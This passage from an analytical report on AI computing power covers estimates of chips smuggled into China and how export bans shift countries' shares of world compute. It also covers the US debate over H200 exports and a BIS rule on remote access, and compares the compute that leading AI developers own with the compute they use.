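An earlier ChinaTalk simulation gave 452,000 H100e for the same two years. Epoch AI's median is 47 per cent higher in H100e but only 23 per cent higher in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian records, converted at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, would amount to about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

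Public records probably capture only part of the trade in diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low.

### The effect of an export ban

An export ban affects additions immediately but changes the stock slowly. Suppose a country has 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and has been buying a tenth of all new chips. A ban stops its imports on 1 January 2026. In the table, worldwide sales grow 2.2-fold a year and no chips retire.

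| End of year | World total | Country's total, no domestic chips | Share | Country's total, 1 million domestic H100e a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 2 million | 10% | 2 million | 10% |
| 2026 | 49 million | 2 million | 4.1% | 3 million | 6.1% |
| 2027 | 114 million | 2 million | 1.8% | 4 million | 3.5% |
| 2028 | 256 million | 2 million | 0.8% | 5 million | 2.0% |

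Without domestic production, the country's share of additions drops from 10 per cent to zero on the first day of the ban, but it keeps its existing chips. Its share of the world total then halves each time that total doubles. With domestic production, its computing power grows 2.5-fold by 2028 while its share falls by four-fifths. People can therefore cite the growth to call the ban a failure or the falling share to call it a success.

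Installed capacity can even rise after a complete ban. If the country's purchases had been tripling every year and chips took three months to install, only about 1.5 million of its 2 million H100e would be running when the ban began. The rest would start running over the next three months, raising installed capacity by a third.

China's purchases of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first American restrictions, show how quickly a country's share can shrink when sales to it stop. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought the equivalent of about 155,000 H100s in these chips before a stricter rule stopped sales in October 2023. These chips made up 9 per cent of the computing power that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2023. Two years later, they made up 0.8 per cent of the total, even if all of them were still running.

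Some legal supply continued after that rule because Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with it. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100 equivalents, before the next restriction in April 2025.

### Production and stock figures in the export debate

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The figure supported the view that China could not easily replace the chips it was no longer allowed to buy, but Kessler warned against complacency because China was investing heavily in production. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

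Huang could point to Huawei's lead over Nvidia in China after H20 exports stopped. Supporters of the controls could reply that Huawei gained this lead partly because Nvidia's legal sales had collapsed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) that smuggling significantly undermined US export controls. Epoch AI's later median estimate supports this relative to China's total AI computing power, since smuggled chips made up about a third of it, but they were only about 3 per cent of the world total.

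In January 2026, the American government began considering applications to export H200s to China. Exporters must show that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor production capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. This condition became harder to meet as chips grew scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argued in May that chip production now limited how fast companies could add computing power, and that the United States therefore had more reason to direct each chip to its most valuable use.

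The argument is strongest for chips that factories have not yet made. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the start of 2026, and exporting those would not use any new manufacturing capacity, although American customers might have wanted them too.

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia could export a million H200s to China. That would be about 3 per cent of the 33 million H100e that vendors were on course to sell in 2026, but it would add more than half to the computing power in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Supporters of exports can therefore correctly say that the sale would hardly affect world supply, and opponents that it would greatly strengthen China.

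In November 2026, BIS announced a new rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Demand had moved to data centres in neighbouring countries as the bans on sales to China tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using these data centres to get around existing restrictions.

The rule applies to installed chips as well as new shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can require authorisation if their use changes, and that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company can use about 760 H100s before the rule applies.

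It is less certain that the law allows this. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* measures the rule's effect as a delay: how much later China reaches a given amount of installed computing power. If a rule removes a share r of a stock that grows by a factor of g a year, the delay is roughly

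delay in months = 12 × ln[1 ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ ln g

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models. Losing a third of the stock of computing power causes a delay of 7 months if the stock doubles every year, or 4.4 months if it triples. In ChinaTalk's more detailed model, each tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require the rule to stop about half.

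A country that is behind in computing power need not be equally far behind in AI models. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about sixteen times China's training capacity, but that the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. It attributed part of China's success to distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one.

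### Owners and users

A company's share also depends on whether we count the chips it owns or the chips it uses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American hyperscalers, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 25 per cent, mostly in TPUs.

These companies rent much of their computing power to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much the five developers with the most computing power had available in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The table compares its median estimates with the 16 million H100e that would have been running if installation took one quarter.

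| Developer | Used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | About 5 million (Google) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | About 2.3 million (Meta) |
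| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | Most of what it uses |
| Total | 6.1 million | – | 38% | – |

The new medians are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's running total. The five would have used 31 per cent of all chips sold, or 51 per cent of the 12 million H100e running if installation took two quarters. The 51 per cent is probably too high, because with a longer lag Google and Meta would also have fewer working chips to give their AI laboratories.

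The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Meta uses many chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Counting all of a company's chips toward its AI laboratory would put Google far ahead of OpenAI. The estimates of use put OpenAI slightly ahead, but the intervals overlap widely.

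A user's share also depends on what counts as use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its estimate for OpenAI, and including them might raise the estimate by about 25 per cent.

A rental contract can change users' shares without any new chips. When SpaceXAI agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026, about 300,000 H100e moved from SpaceXAI's share to Anthropic's. This was a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and about half of what SpaceXAI had. The chips' owner and the world total stayed the same.

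When Chinese companies use data centres in Southeast Asia, the chips' location, owner and user can be in three different countries. ChinaTalk estimates that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. These chips count towards Malaysia and Indonesia by location, but mostly towards China by use. Those at the Batam site could count towards the United States by owner, because the American company Oracle is the provider there.

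Users' shares can also change quickly through growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 per cent of the running total at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Soon afterwards, they could grow no faster than the world total.
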